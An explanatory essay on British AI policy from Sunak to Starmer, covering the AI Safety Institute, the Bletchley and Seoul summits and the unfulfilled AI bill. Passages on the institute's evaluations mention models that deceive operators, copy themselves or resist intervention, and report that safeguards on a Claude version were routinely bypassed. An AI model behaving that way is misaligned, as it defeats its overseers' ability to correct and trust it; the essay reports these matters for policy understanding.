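# Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI risk, safety and opportunity

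## What did Rishi Sunak say about AI risk, and why did he not want to legislate?

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was prime minister from 25 October 2022 to 5 July 2024. Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, succeeded him and held office until 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham, also of Labour, took over. These dates come from the UK government's biographies, *The Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP* and *The Rt Hon Sir Keir Starmer KCB KC MP*, and its page *Prime Minister*. Sunak raised the extreme risks of AI with other heads of government and set up a state body to test AI models, but he passed no law on AI. He gave most of his reasons for not legislating in one speech in October 2023.

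Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies make. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that the government's 2023 definition covered any highly capable general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks and that matches or surpasses the most advanced models of the day. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Pre-deployment testing is an outside body's examination of a model before the developer releases it.

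### The Royal Society speech

Sunak traces his concern to a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023 with the heads of three AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He described the meeting to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons. The three executives told him their technology was improving faster than they had expected and would bring new risks that he would have to deal with while in office.

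Sunak (2023) spoke about the risks of AI at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, he said it would have been easier to talk about the opportunities. His government had just published its own analysis of the dangers, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, a step he called highly unusual.

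Sunak said AI might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists could use it to do more damage and spread more fear, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. Last, he said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" people could lose control of AI, a danger he connected with what is sometimes called superintelligence. The other three dangers are all forms of misuse, and he did not say how likely they were.

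He then quoted a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier that year, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He said he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen.

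Sunak's warning and his reassurance are more compatible than they may seem. He argued that leaders had a duty to act because, however unlikely these outcomes were, the consequences would be incredibly serious, and the biggest developers were themselves warning of them. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify government spending without giving private citizens, who can do nothing about it, a reason to lose sleep. Computer Weekly reported the reassurance as a remark about AI risks in general, but in the speech it directly follows the statement about extinction and applies to that risk. Sunak promised protection against the risks from weapons and crime but did not call them improbable.

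Loss of control has since become a higher priority. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Sunak talked about the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. His plan had three parts: building the state's capacity to test AI, holding the summit, and spreading the benefits of AI through the country. For the third part, he announced almost £1bn for a supercomputer, £2.5bn for quantum computers and £100m for using AI in the search for treatments for previously incurable diseases. The government's new AI safety taskforce had received £100m, which he said was more than any other country had spent on this purpose. Supercomputers cost more than researchers, so the sums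 are a poor guide to his priorities, but he clearly did not want AI to slow down. He also gave the everyday example of staff preparing papers for benefits tribunals, who used to produce about 11 bundles a week and could do the same work with AI in less than an hour.

Sunak saw no conflict between this and the warnings. He said that "the future of AI is safe AI" and that a country that led in safety would attract the jobs and investment. On that view, testing is part of industrial policy, and a law that drove developers away would help neither safety nor the economy.

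### Test first, legislate later

His case against early legislation can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The only people testing the safety of AI are the companies that build it. They do not always fully understand what their models could become capable of, and competition pushes them to build quickly. They should not be "marking their own homework".
2. Judging threats to national security is work that only governments can do properly, and no body other than a state has both the means and the right to protect the public.
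3. Nobody can write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".
4. British policy should presume in favour of innovation.

Therefore the state should first build its own ability to evaluate AI models, and decide about regulation afterwards.

When journalists pressed him on the word "afterwards" the same morning, his answer, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, was to "first build the understanding" and then "move to something more practical down the line". He was more definite a week later, at the close of the summit. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* reported him saying that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws. So in 2023 Sunak himself presented his position as a case for delaying legislation.

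How much delay the argument supports depends on the kind of law. The third premise has real force against a law that sets out what a model must not be able to do, or which safeguards a developer must build into it, because legislators who don't know what the models can do will write such a law badly. But Parliament could have passed a law in 2023 that only required the largest developers to give government testers each new model before release. It could have written that law while knowing little about the models, because the purpose of the access is to find out what they can do. Sunak's other premises support such a law. If competition tempts developers to hurry, it may one day tempt one of them to skip the outside test. And if only the state has the legitimacy to protect people, it is odd that the state should need a developer's permission to examine its model.

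Sunak's argument in October 2023 therefore supports waiting before setting standards for models, but it does not justify relying on companies to give access voluntarily. On that point, he said in the speech only that the companies had already given Britain privileged access. By 2026 he had a fuller answer, based on trust. He told Smith on Tools and Weapons that he had taken pains to explain that the new institute was "not a regulator". He said the companies shared their models because the testers were their technical equals and were not looking for "a stick to beat them".

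The point about trust has some merit, because a company will show less to an examiner who can punish it for what he finds. But Parliament could penalise companies for refusing the test and not for the result, and the point is much weaker against such a law.

On 2 December 2026, more than three years and two changes of prime minister after the speech, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government still put international agreement before a dedicated AI law. The government hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get common standards.

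### The objections of October 2023

Many of Sunak's critics thought he was worrying about the wrong risks. Computer Weekly covered a Royal Society panel on the eve of the speech, where Ben Brooks of Stability AI complained that the emphasis on frontier models drew attention to "a small basket of speculative risks" and away from everyday ones. He thought the most neglected risk was a collapse of competition. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge feared that a few firms could use AI to build new monopolies and dictate terms to the rest of the economy, and noted that this was not on the summit's agenda. Other speakers raised the working conditions of the people who label training data. After the speech, Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect objected that the summit had no place for workers or unions.

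Academics made similar complaints in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, doubted that thinking about long-term risks "without any supporting data" would yield much, because extrapolation is often no better than chance. He wanted researchers to study the misbehaviour of San Francisco's robotaxis instead. Matthias Holweg of the Saïd Business School said the existential fears were misplaced and the present danger was systems that decide who gets access to finance or education.

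Sunak had partly anticipated this. He had granted that experts disagreed about the extreme risks, and had promised that the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to those extreme risks. One of the Oxford critics, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, was relieved to find more about near-term harms in the government's reports than he had expected. Sunak later replied more bluntly on Tools and Weapons, arguing that a safety agenda that drifts into social questions becomes a partisan issue, while one confined to national security can keep support across the political spectrum. This may well be right as tactics, and it explains why a summit's host might leave monopoly off the agenda, but it doesn't show that monopoly matters less.

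Events have supported Sunak more than the critics who accused him of speculation. In 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of new security vulnerabilities in software. Ritchie then wrote in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for regulating such models had relied in 2024 on hypothetical capabilities, and that these had now arrived. This is awkward for Sunak, who did not want to legislate, because Ritchie concluded that the time for waiting was over and that a Burnham government should introduce the binding regulation Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto.

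Mittelstadt mainly objected to the premise that AI is poorly understood. He called it "overly bleak", since researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its harms. He also didn't think that law has to wait for the technology. The European Data Protection Directive of 1995 already contained rules on automated data processing, and laws against discrimination express a society's values regardless of the technology a company uses. He argued that a government that waits lets companies decide what can be regulated.

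Sunak and Mittelstadt are arguing about different harms. Parliament can forbid a lender to discriminate without knowing how the lender's software works. But to define when a model gives too much help to someone building a biological weapon, it needs measurements that hardly anyone outside the companies could make in 2023. Sunak's argument is therefore stronger for the risks his critics found speculative than for the ones they cared about.

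Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, objected that serious researchers, many of them women, had raised the alarm for years, but Sunak took an interest only when powerful men with ties to the industry began to talk about risk. His own account of the Downing Street meeting tends to support her on the sequence of events. That doesn't settle whether the advice he received was bad, and he clearly did not follow the industry's interest blindly on one point, since he refused to let companies be the only judges of their own products.

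Peter Kyle, then the Labour opposition's spokesman on science and technology, said that safety must come first and that the country had yet to see concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models, City AM reported.

### Views and roles since leaving office

Sunak stayed on as an MP after losing the July 2024 election. In autumn 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, and he also advises the bank Goldman Sachs. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' jobs until it closed that October, set conditions on the two technology posts. The conditions in ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), on Anthropic, and *Advice Letter* (2025), on Microsoft, were much the same. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, he was not to lobby the British government for either company, approach it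 on their behalf or advise them on contracts with it. He had to limit his advice to strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics. The ban on using privileged information had no end date. He told the committee he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded.

The committee did not think that anyone could reasonably see either job as a reward for decisions he had made in office. But it did find a "reasonable concern" that a former prime minister might seem to offer unfair access and influence, especially while companies were lobbying over AI regulation. He opposed early legislation two years before he took these jobs, so they cannot explain that position, but they are a reason to treat what he has said since with some care.

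Sunak told the columnist Parmy Olson at Bloomberg's New Economy Forum in November 2025, "The right thing to do here is not to regulate". ACOBA's *Advice* (2026) covers his unpaid seat on the forum's advisory board. He said companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models. Olson concluded in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (2025) that his view of the risk had softened considerably. In another version of the column, *Soft-pedalling AI regulation is like playing with fire* (2025), when she suggested that companies cooperating voluntarily could change their minds, he replied, "So far we haven't reached that point, which is positive".

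Sunak still resisted legislation in 2025, but his reason had changed. In 2023 he thought too little was known about AI to legislate, and testing was supposed to fill that gap. By 2025 he argued that voluntary testing worked, an argument that holds only while companies agree to be tested.

Sunak's position shifted again in response to Mythos. Anthropic held the model back from general release in the spring of 2026 and gave selected users early access, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had the same tool. Sunak approved of this "gated release" on Tools and Weapons, and admitted that as an adviser to Anthropic he would say that. But nobody had specified which models such a procedure applies to, who gets access or who decides, and he thought governments probably could no longer rely on an "ad hoc approach". At a minimum, he wanted a threshold above which developers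 submit their models to an independent expert body, preferably one linked to government. He spoke of guidelines, guardrails and a framework, but did not say whether he meant a statute. Without a statute, it is hard to see what would make a reluctant developer comply.

Sunak has become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs since 2023, when he spoke of the jobs it would create. Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, found him open to the idea that AI might differ from earlier technologies, for two reasons. Electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, so old jobs may disappear before new ones appear. AI also affects so many occupations at once that people who lose their jobs may have no unaffected occupation to move into. In April 2026 he called graduates' fears about entry-level jobs "justified", according to HR Grapevine's *Ex-PM Rishi Sunak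 warns AI is 'flattening' entry-level jobs market* (2026). He based this on what chief executives had told him in private, which is suggestive but hard to check.

His remedy is to replace National Insurance, a levy on wages, with taxes on company profits, according to Eastern Eye's *Rishi Sunak warns AI is already squeezing jobs for young workers*. City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring* summarises an article he wrote for The Times, in which he argued that employers pay National Insurance when they hire a person but pay no equivalent when they deploy AI.

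Sunak still wants companies to adopt AI quickly. At a Goldman Sachs event in Birmingham in March 2026, he told business leaders that speed of adoption is "everything", and that AI would have twice the impact of the Industrial Revolution in half the time (Ahmed, 2026, *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI*). This advice is in tension with his fear that rapid adoption across the economy could harm the labour market. His answer to Elliott was that Britain has more to lose by falling behind because it has many knowledge workers. He likes the example of the printing press, which was invented in Germany but made money for the Dutch.

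Sunak told Elliott he wished that as prime minister he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming", both to explain what AI could do for families and public services and to reassure people who were anxious about it. He said a prime minister can drive only a handful of personal priorities through the system, and that AI should be one of three.

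## What did Sunak's government build, and what did the Bletchley summit achieve?

In April 2023, Sunak's government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, a research team with an initial £100m. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data, like the ones behind ChatGPT. In June, Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018, as the taskforce's chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and agreed to give up his holdings in companies that build foundation models.

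Ministers modelled the new team on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic and promised it the same "agility and delegated authority". It had less formal freedom than that suggests. In its first progress report, in September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up, but one that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way. But it had Sunak's backing, and he gave up Ollie Ilott, who had run his domestic private office, to be its director.

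### Hiring researchers into government

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth tracked progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience. The total rose from 3 to 50 in eleven weeks, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 in its second report, at the end of October. These totals reflect hiring and do not show whether the researchers had found anything out. But hiring was the hard part. Hogarth admitted that the government could not match AI companies' pay and had to compete "on mission". His recruits included Jade Leung, who had led work on AI governance at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI. By May 2024 the team had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

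In September Hogarth also announced an advisory board and a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which he said reflected the seriousness of the risks at the frontier. Three of the board's first seven members came from national security: the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Close ties between AI safety and the security services therefore date from Sunak's time. The other members included two well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and a general practitioner, Helen Stokes-Lampard. The vice chair was Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organise the summit and later wrote Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

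The Taskforce saved time by working with outside specialists, and had 11 partner organisations by the end of October. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether the models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Apollo Research looked for models that deceive their users, Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and the Collective Intelligence Project sent its two founders to develop tests of AI's effects on society.

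### The AI Safety Institute

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute kept only the Taskforce's safety research. The department's policy staff took over its other work, which was finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the British AI industry. The government promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) estimated the institute's budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart.

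Ministers set out its purpose in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): to keep Britain and the rest of the world from being caught out by sudden progress in AI. It had three functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on making them safe, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The evaluations were to cover four areas:

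- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model helps people carry out cybercrime, acquire weapons or spread disinformation on a large scale.
- **Societal impacts:** bias, discrimination, invasion of privacy, psychological harm and damage to democracy.
- **Safety and security of the system:** how easily a determined attacker can get round a model's safeguards or steal the model.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself, resist attempts to intervene, or help to build more powerful AI.

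The institute's original scope included the everyday harms that Sunak's critics accused him of neglecting. The government also defined AI safety broadly, to include psychological, social and economic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. It used "AI security" much more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems themselves from attack, and made the institute responsible for both. This broad remit did not guarantee equal effort across all these areas, and the government left the institute free to adjust its activities.

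The institute had no power to make a company do anything. The government said the institute was not a regulator, would not decide what the regulations should be, would bear no responsibility for the decision to release a model, and would not declare any model safe. There is a good scientific reason not to declare a model safe. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus has shown that the model can do it. If the tester fails, the model may be harmless, or the tester may have asked the wrong questions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

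### Who came to Bletchley Park

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, among them heads of government, ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Sunak had chosen Bletchley Park because British codebreakers, including Alan Turing, worked there in the Second World War. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced an American AI safety institute on the first day, as Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* reported.

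China was the most disputed guest. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, recalled that some people had not wanted him to invite it and others had thought he could never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong", he said, because China had signed. Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, made the same point to MPs a week later and added that China had agreed to keep working together in the long term (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023)).

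China's signature refuted the people who had predicted that it would never sign, but not those who thought it should have stayed away, since they may have worried about what a rival would learn or gain from being there. Sunak's better argument was that a serious strategy has to begin by engaging all the leading AI powers. Leaving a country out does not stop it from building a dangerous model. In practice, he engaged China on general principles but left it out of the separate agreement on testing, which he described as one between companies and "like-minded governments", and this limited both the risk and the benefit of inviting China.

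### The declaration

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists all 29, counting the EU. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed the danger to misuse and problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that bias, privacy and fairness needed to be addressed, but didn't mention monopoly or the treatment of workers, two of the complaints critics had made in October. They said the companies developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and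 encouraged them to be open about how they plan to manage the risks.

None of this is binding. The governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to act, and each may follow its own approach to suit its circumstances and laws. They did not define a dangerous capability, set a deadline for a policy or appoint anyone to check on progress. The most definite plan in the text is to meet again in 2024.

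Sunak said that until that week the world had not had a shared understanding of the risks. The understanding it gained was fairly limited, because participants still disagreed about which risks to prioritise. But the American and Chinese governments had now both signed a statement that AI could cause catastrophic harm, which made it harder to dismiss the idea as a concern of only a few researchers.

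The declaration did not include the summit's bolder ideas. Several participants wanted to eventually give the companies' voluntary commitments a legal basis. Some suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before deploying them, or that governments should test models during training. The participants left these proposals for later summits in South Korea and France.

### The scientific report

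The countries also agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess the research on global warming for governments. Bengio's group was to summarise existing research without recommending policies. Each country could nominate an expert to an advisory panel, and staff from the AI Safety Institute coordinated the work.

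The International AI Safety Report first appeared as an interim version in May 2024, with contributions from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. The full report followed shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, as Kyle, by then technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee. The report was probably Bletchley's most solid product, since it existed within months and didn't depend on the companies' goodwill. It was not fully independent at the start, because Bengio sat on the institute's advisory board and the institute ran his secretariat. The international panel provided some protection against British influence.

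### The agreement on testing

On the second day of the summit, Sunak announced what he called a landmark agreement for governments and companies to test new models together before their release. The EU and ten countries took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

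Donelan told MPs that the government had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is much weaker. In this statement by the British chair, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and agreed that outside evaluation should happen before and after a model's deployment. But no company promised in the statement to hand over a particular model by a particular date, with enough time to examine it. The governments accepted a role mainly in testing models developed in their own countries. Most of the companies were American, so on this wording the US government had the main responsibility for testing their models.

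According to the UK government's summary of the summit, the companies went somewhat further. They agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and Britain welcomed their commitments to let the new institute test models before deployment. A company that later refused such testing would clearly have gone against the spirit of the announcement, though it is hard to find a sentence in the published statement that it would have violated.

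### What the companies let the institute see

Sunak had obtained the promise of access before the summit, when he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street in May 2023, TIME reported. He made it public a few weeks later, announcing that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*). Because the wording was "early or priority", a company could arguably have kept the promise by giving officials priority access to a model it had already released.

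Officials then had to find out what the companies had promised them. They first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. With the weights, testers can study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because the weights are their most valuable property, other governments would have wanted them too, and each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal them. The government dropped the request, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. TIME concluded that the companies had the upper hand. That seems right, though the government lost less than it might appear, because it could run its planned tests through a chat interface and did not yet have the people to study weights. Irving said he would ask for the weights again if the institute needed them.

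Testing on a company's own computers also carried the risk that its employees would watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. The testers asked about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, on the theory that a model able to give detailed help with the harmless virus could do the same with the dangerous one.

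*AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, from The Verge Today, cites a Financial Times report that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. Both questions were fair. On the second, no rule prevented a company from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests.

By the spring of 2024, Politico was reporting that the institute had been unable to access some unreleased models. In May, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that this, if true, "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". It asked the government to list the models it had tested before release, say whether the developers had changed anything as a result, and name any company that had refused access. The department did not respond when Computer Weekly asked about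 the tests for its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. That month the institute wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies", but mentioned only one frontier model it had tested before deployment.

The committee published the government's formal reply in January 2025, after Starmer had become prime minister. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the government said the institute was working with several developers, but many of the details were too commercially sensitive to publish.

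Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year*, in November 2024, that the institute had evaluated 16 models. Some may already have been on the market, since the institute also tests released models. TIME identified at least three that the institute had tested before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. All three came from the companies that had made the original promise in 2023, and TIME named no such test for any company that joined at Bletchley. So Politico's report and the institute's claim of real engagement can both be true. Some companies cooperated, but outsiders cannot tell how many others refused, because nobody has published the requests and refusals.

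It is also unclear what the tests changed. The Gemini Ultra test found no significant new risks, according to two of TIME's sources. Joint British and American tests of a version of Claude showed that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards. The institute often did not disclose its results or whether the company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The tests may have prevented harm, but the public could not verify that.

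In February 2024, Sunak's government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems, because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". It left office without introducing any. Companies still decide whether to give the institute access to their models. Anthropic gave it the Mythos model in April 2026 but declined to submit its latest model in September, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.

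### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, six weeks before Sunak lost office. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They promised to assess their models' risks at every stage from development to use, set thresholds above which a risk would be unacceptable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so.

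This promise went further than any the companies had made at Bletchley, where they agreed to support testing but not to act on the results. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Sunak had founded an institute to avoid relying on companies to assess themselves. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building chemical or biological weapons. Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments but said that governments would have to add regulation.

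The first prominent complaint of a breach came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*). Google DeepMind said it had shared the model with the institute, but it had not done so before the release.

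## How did Keir Starmer change the government's approach to AI?

Labour promised the law that Sunak had put off in its campaign for the July 2024 election. When the manifesto came out, LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported that the party would impose binding regulation on the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Kyle had already said in opposition that these companies should have to report plans to train models above a certain level of capability, accept safety testing under independent oversight, and keep their information tightly secured. The testing requirement could have replaced the voluntary access on which the AI Safety Institute depended.

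Starmer was prime minister for two years, and his government never introduced the bill.

### The bill that never came

The promise weakened within weeks. In July 2024, the government set out its planned laws in Starmer's first King's Speech, which the monarch reads when a session of Parliament opens. The government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this somewhat more tentative than the manifesto. Kyle was firmer in a written statement on 3 February 2025, *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI* (UK Parliament, 2025). He said the government would keep its manifesto promise through "highly targeted legislation", which would build on the companies' voluntary commitments from Seoul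 and strengthen the institute.

After that, the plan expanded and fell behind schedule. According to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025), observers had first expected a bill in March 2025, but by October ministers were planning a comprehensive bill that also covered copyright and would not appear before the next King's Speech. The wider scope probably hurt its chances, because copyright concerns publishers and musicians across the country, whereas a bill about a few developers would have had few opponents. In January 2026, Hersey (2026) of the regulatory news service MLex wrote that it was no longer clear when a bill might come, if at all.

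The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the government instead put AI measures into other bills, such as a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let companies test new products in controlled trials called "sandboxes". When asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords on 16 July, four days before Starmer left office, a minister pointed to that bill and to the institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A private member's bill to create an AI Authority had reached the Lords in March 2025 but got no further than its first reading, according to *Part 1*, a guide by the law firm RPC.

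In another Lords exchange, recorded in Hansard as *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a minister gave the usual reason for having no bill, which is that "AI is already regulated in the UK" because each regulator applies its own rules to AI in its own field. That is a fair reply to calls for a general AI law covering medicine, lending and recruitment, but it does not address the manifesto promise, because no sector's regulator is responsible for a developer's decision to release a general-purpose model.

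Burnham's ministers have given two more reasons for not introducing a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't address models that companies train in America and sell in Britain, which are the ones that worry people.

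Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a stronger case in early December 2026, when he told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Unlike Britain, the EU has an AI law. If that law explains the whole difference, it affects about one release in 25. That is a real drawback, especially if defenders need the missing model against hackers, but it is far from being cut off.

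The government has also sought new powers through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it tabled on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the aim as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the detail left to later regulations. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused, if an essential service such as an energy company relied on the model.

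The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later, Burnham was still promising to pass the bill. If Smith is right about the clause, it comes closer to Labour's 2024 promise than anything Starmer's government did, though only for cybersecurity. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

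The government still has no timetable for a dedicated AI law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for such a law in September, and Business Quarter reports that ministers replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government called a ban the wrong approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In an October speech at Imperial College London, however, Narayan left open the possibility of new laws, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

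### The speech of January 2025

Starmer gave his fullest account of his approach on 13 January 2025, when he launched the Action Plan. Sunak had opened his Royal Society speech with the dangers of AI, but *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025) opens with Deb Kelly, a prison officer who had a stroke and whose doctors used AI to find the blood clot. Starmer then discussed lesson planning, hospital appointments and potholes.

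Starmer dealt with safety briefly in the speech. He acknowledged that experts were warning of risks, said that "the last government was right" to establish the AI Safety Institute and promised to build on it. Unlike Sunak, he didn't say what the risks were. He also didn't explain what the institute tested for.

Starmer then disagreed with Sunak, saying, "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He wanted the state to help decide where companies build AI and who gains from it, and he asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker".

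Starmer's accusation that Sunak had left too much to the market was only partly fair, since Sunak had also promised public money for computing. Starmer's own government had shelved £1.3bn of computing projects in August 2024, a month after taking office and five months before he made the accusation. The Edinburgh supercomputer, the largest public investment in the field, accounted for £800m of this, and the other £500m was for the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers for researchers. Ministers said the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. They revived the supercomputer, to be built at the University of Edinburgh, in June 2025 with £750m.

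Starmer's remark about "the far bigger risk" was about public services, though people often read it as a verdict on AI safety. He had seen managers there avoid new technology because they feared a small risk, and he said the far bigger risk was that others would go ahead and leave Britain behind. That is sensible advice to a hospital considering software that reads scans, but it would be a poor argument about a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Starmer did not use it that way, though he also did not distinguish between the two cases.

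Starmer's position on regulation was very close to Sunak's. "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it", he said, so that regulation would be proportionate and based on science. Sunak had also argued for understanding AI before regulating it, and both men relied on the same institute for that understanding.

Sunak justified waiting to regulate AI by pointing to how little anyone knew about it. Starmer presented the wait as part of a "pro-growth and pro-innovation" policy and told developers that Britain wanted to be their best state partner in the world. He was also more committed to legislation than Sunak, at least on paper, because he said "when we do it" about regulation and his party's manifesto had promised it.

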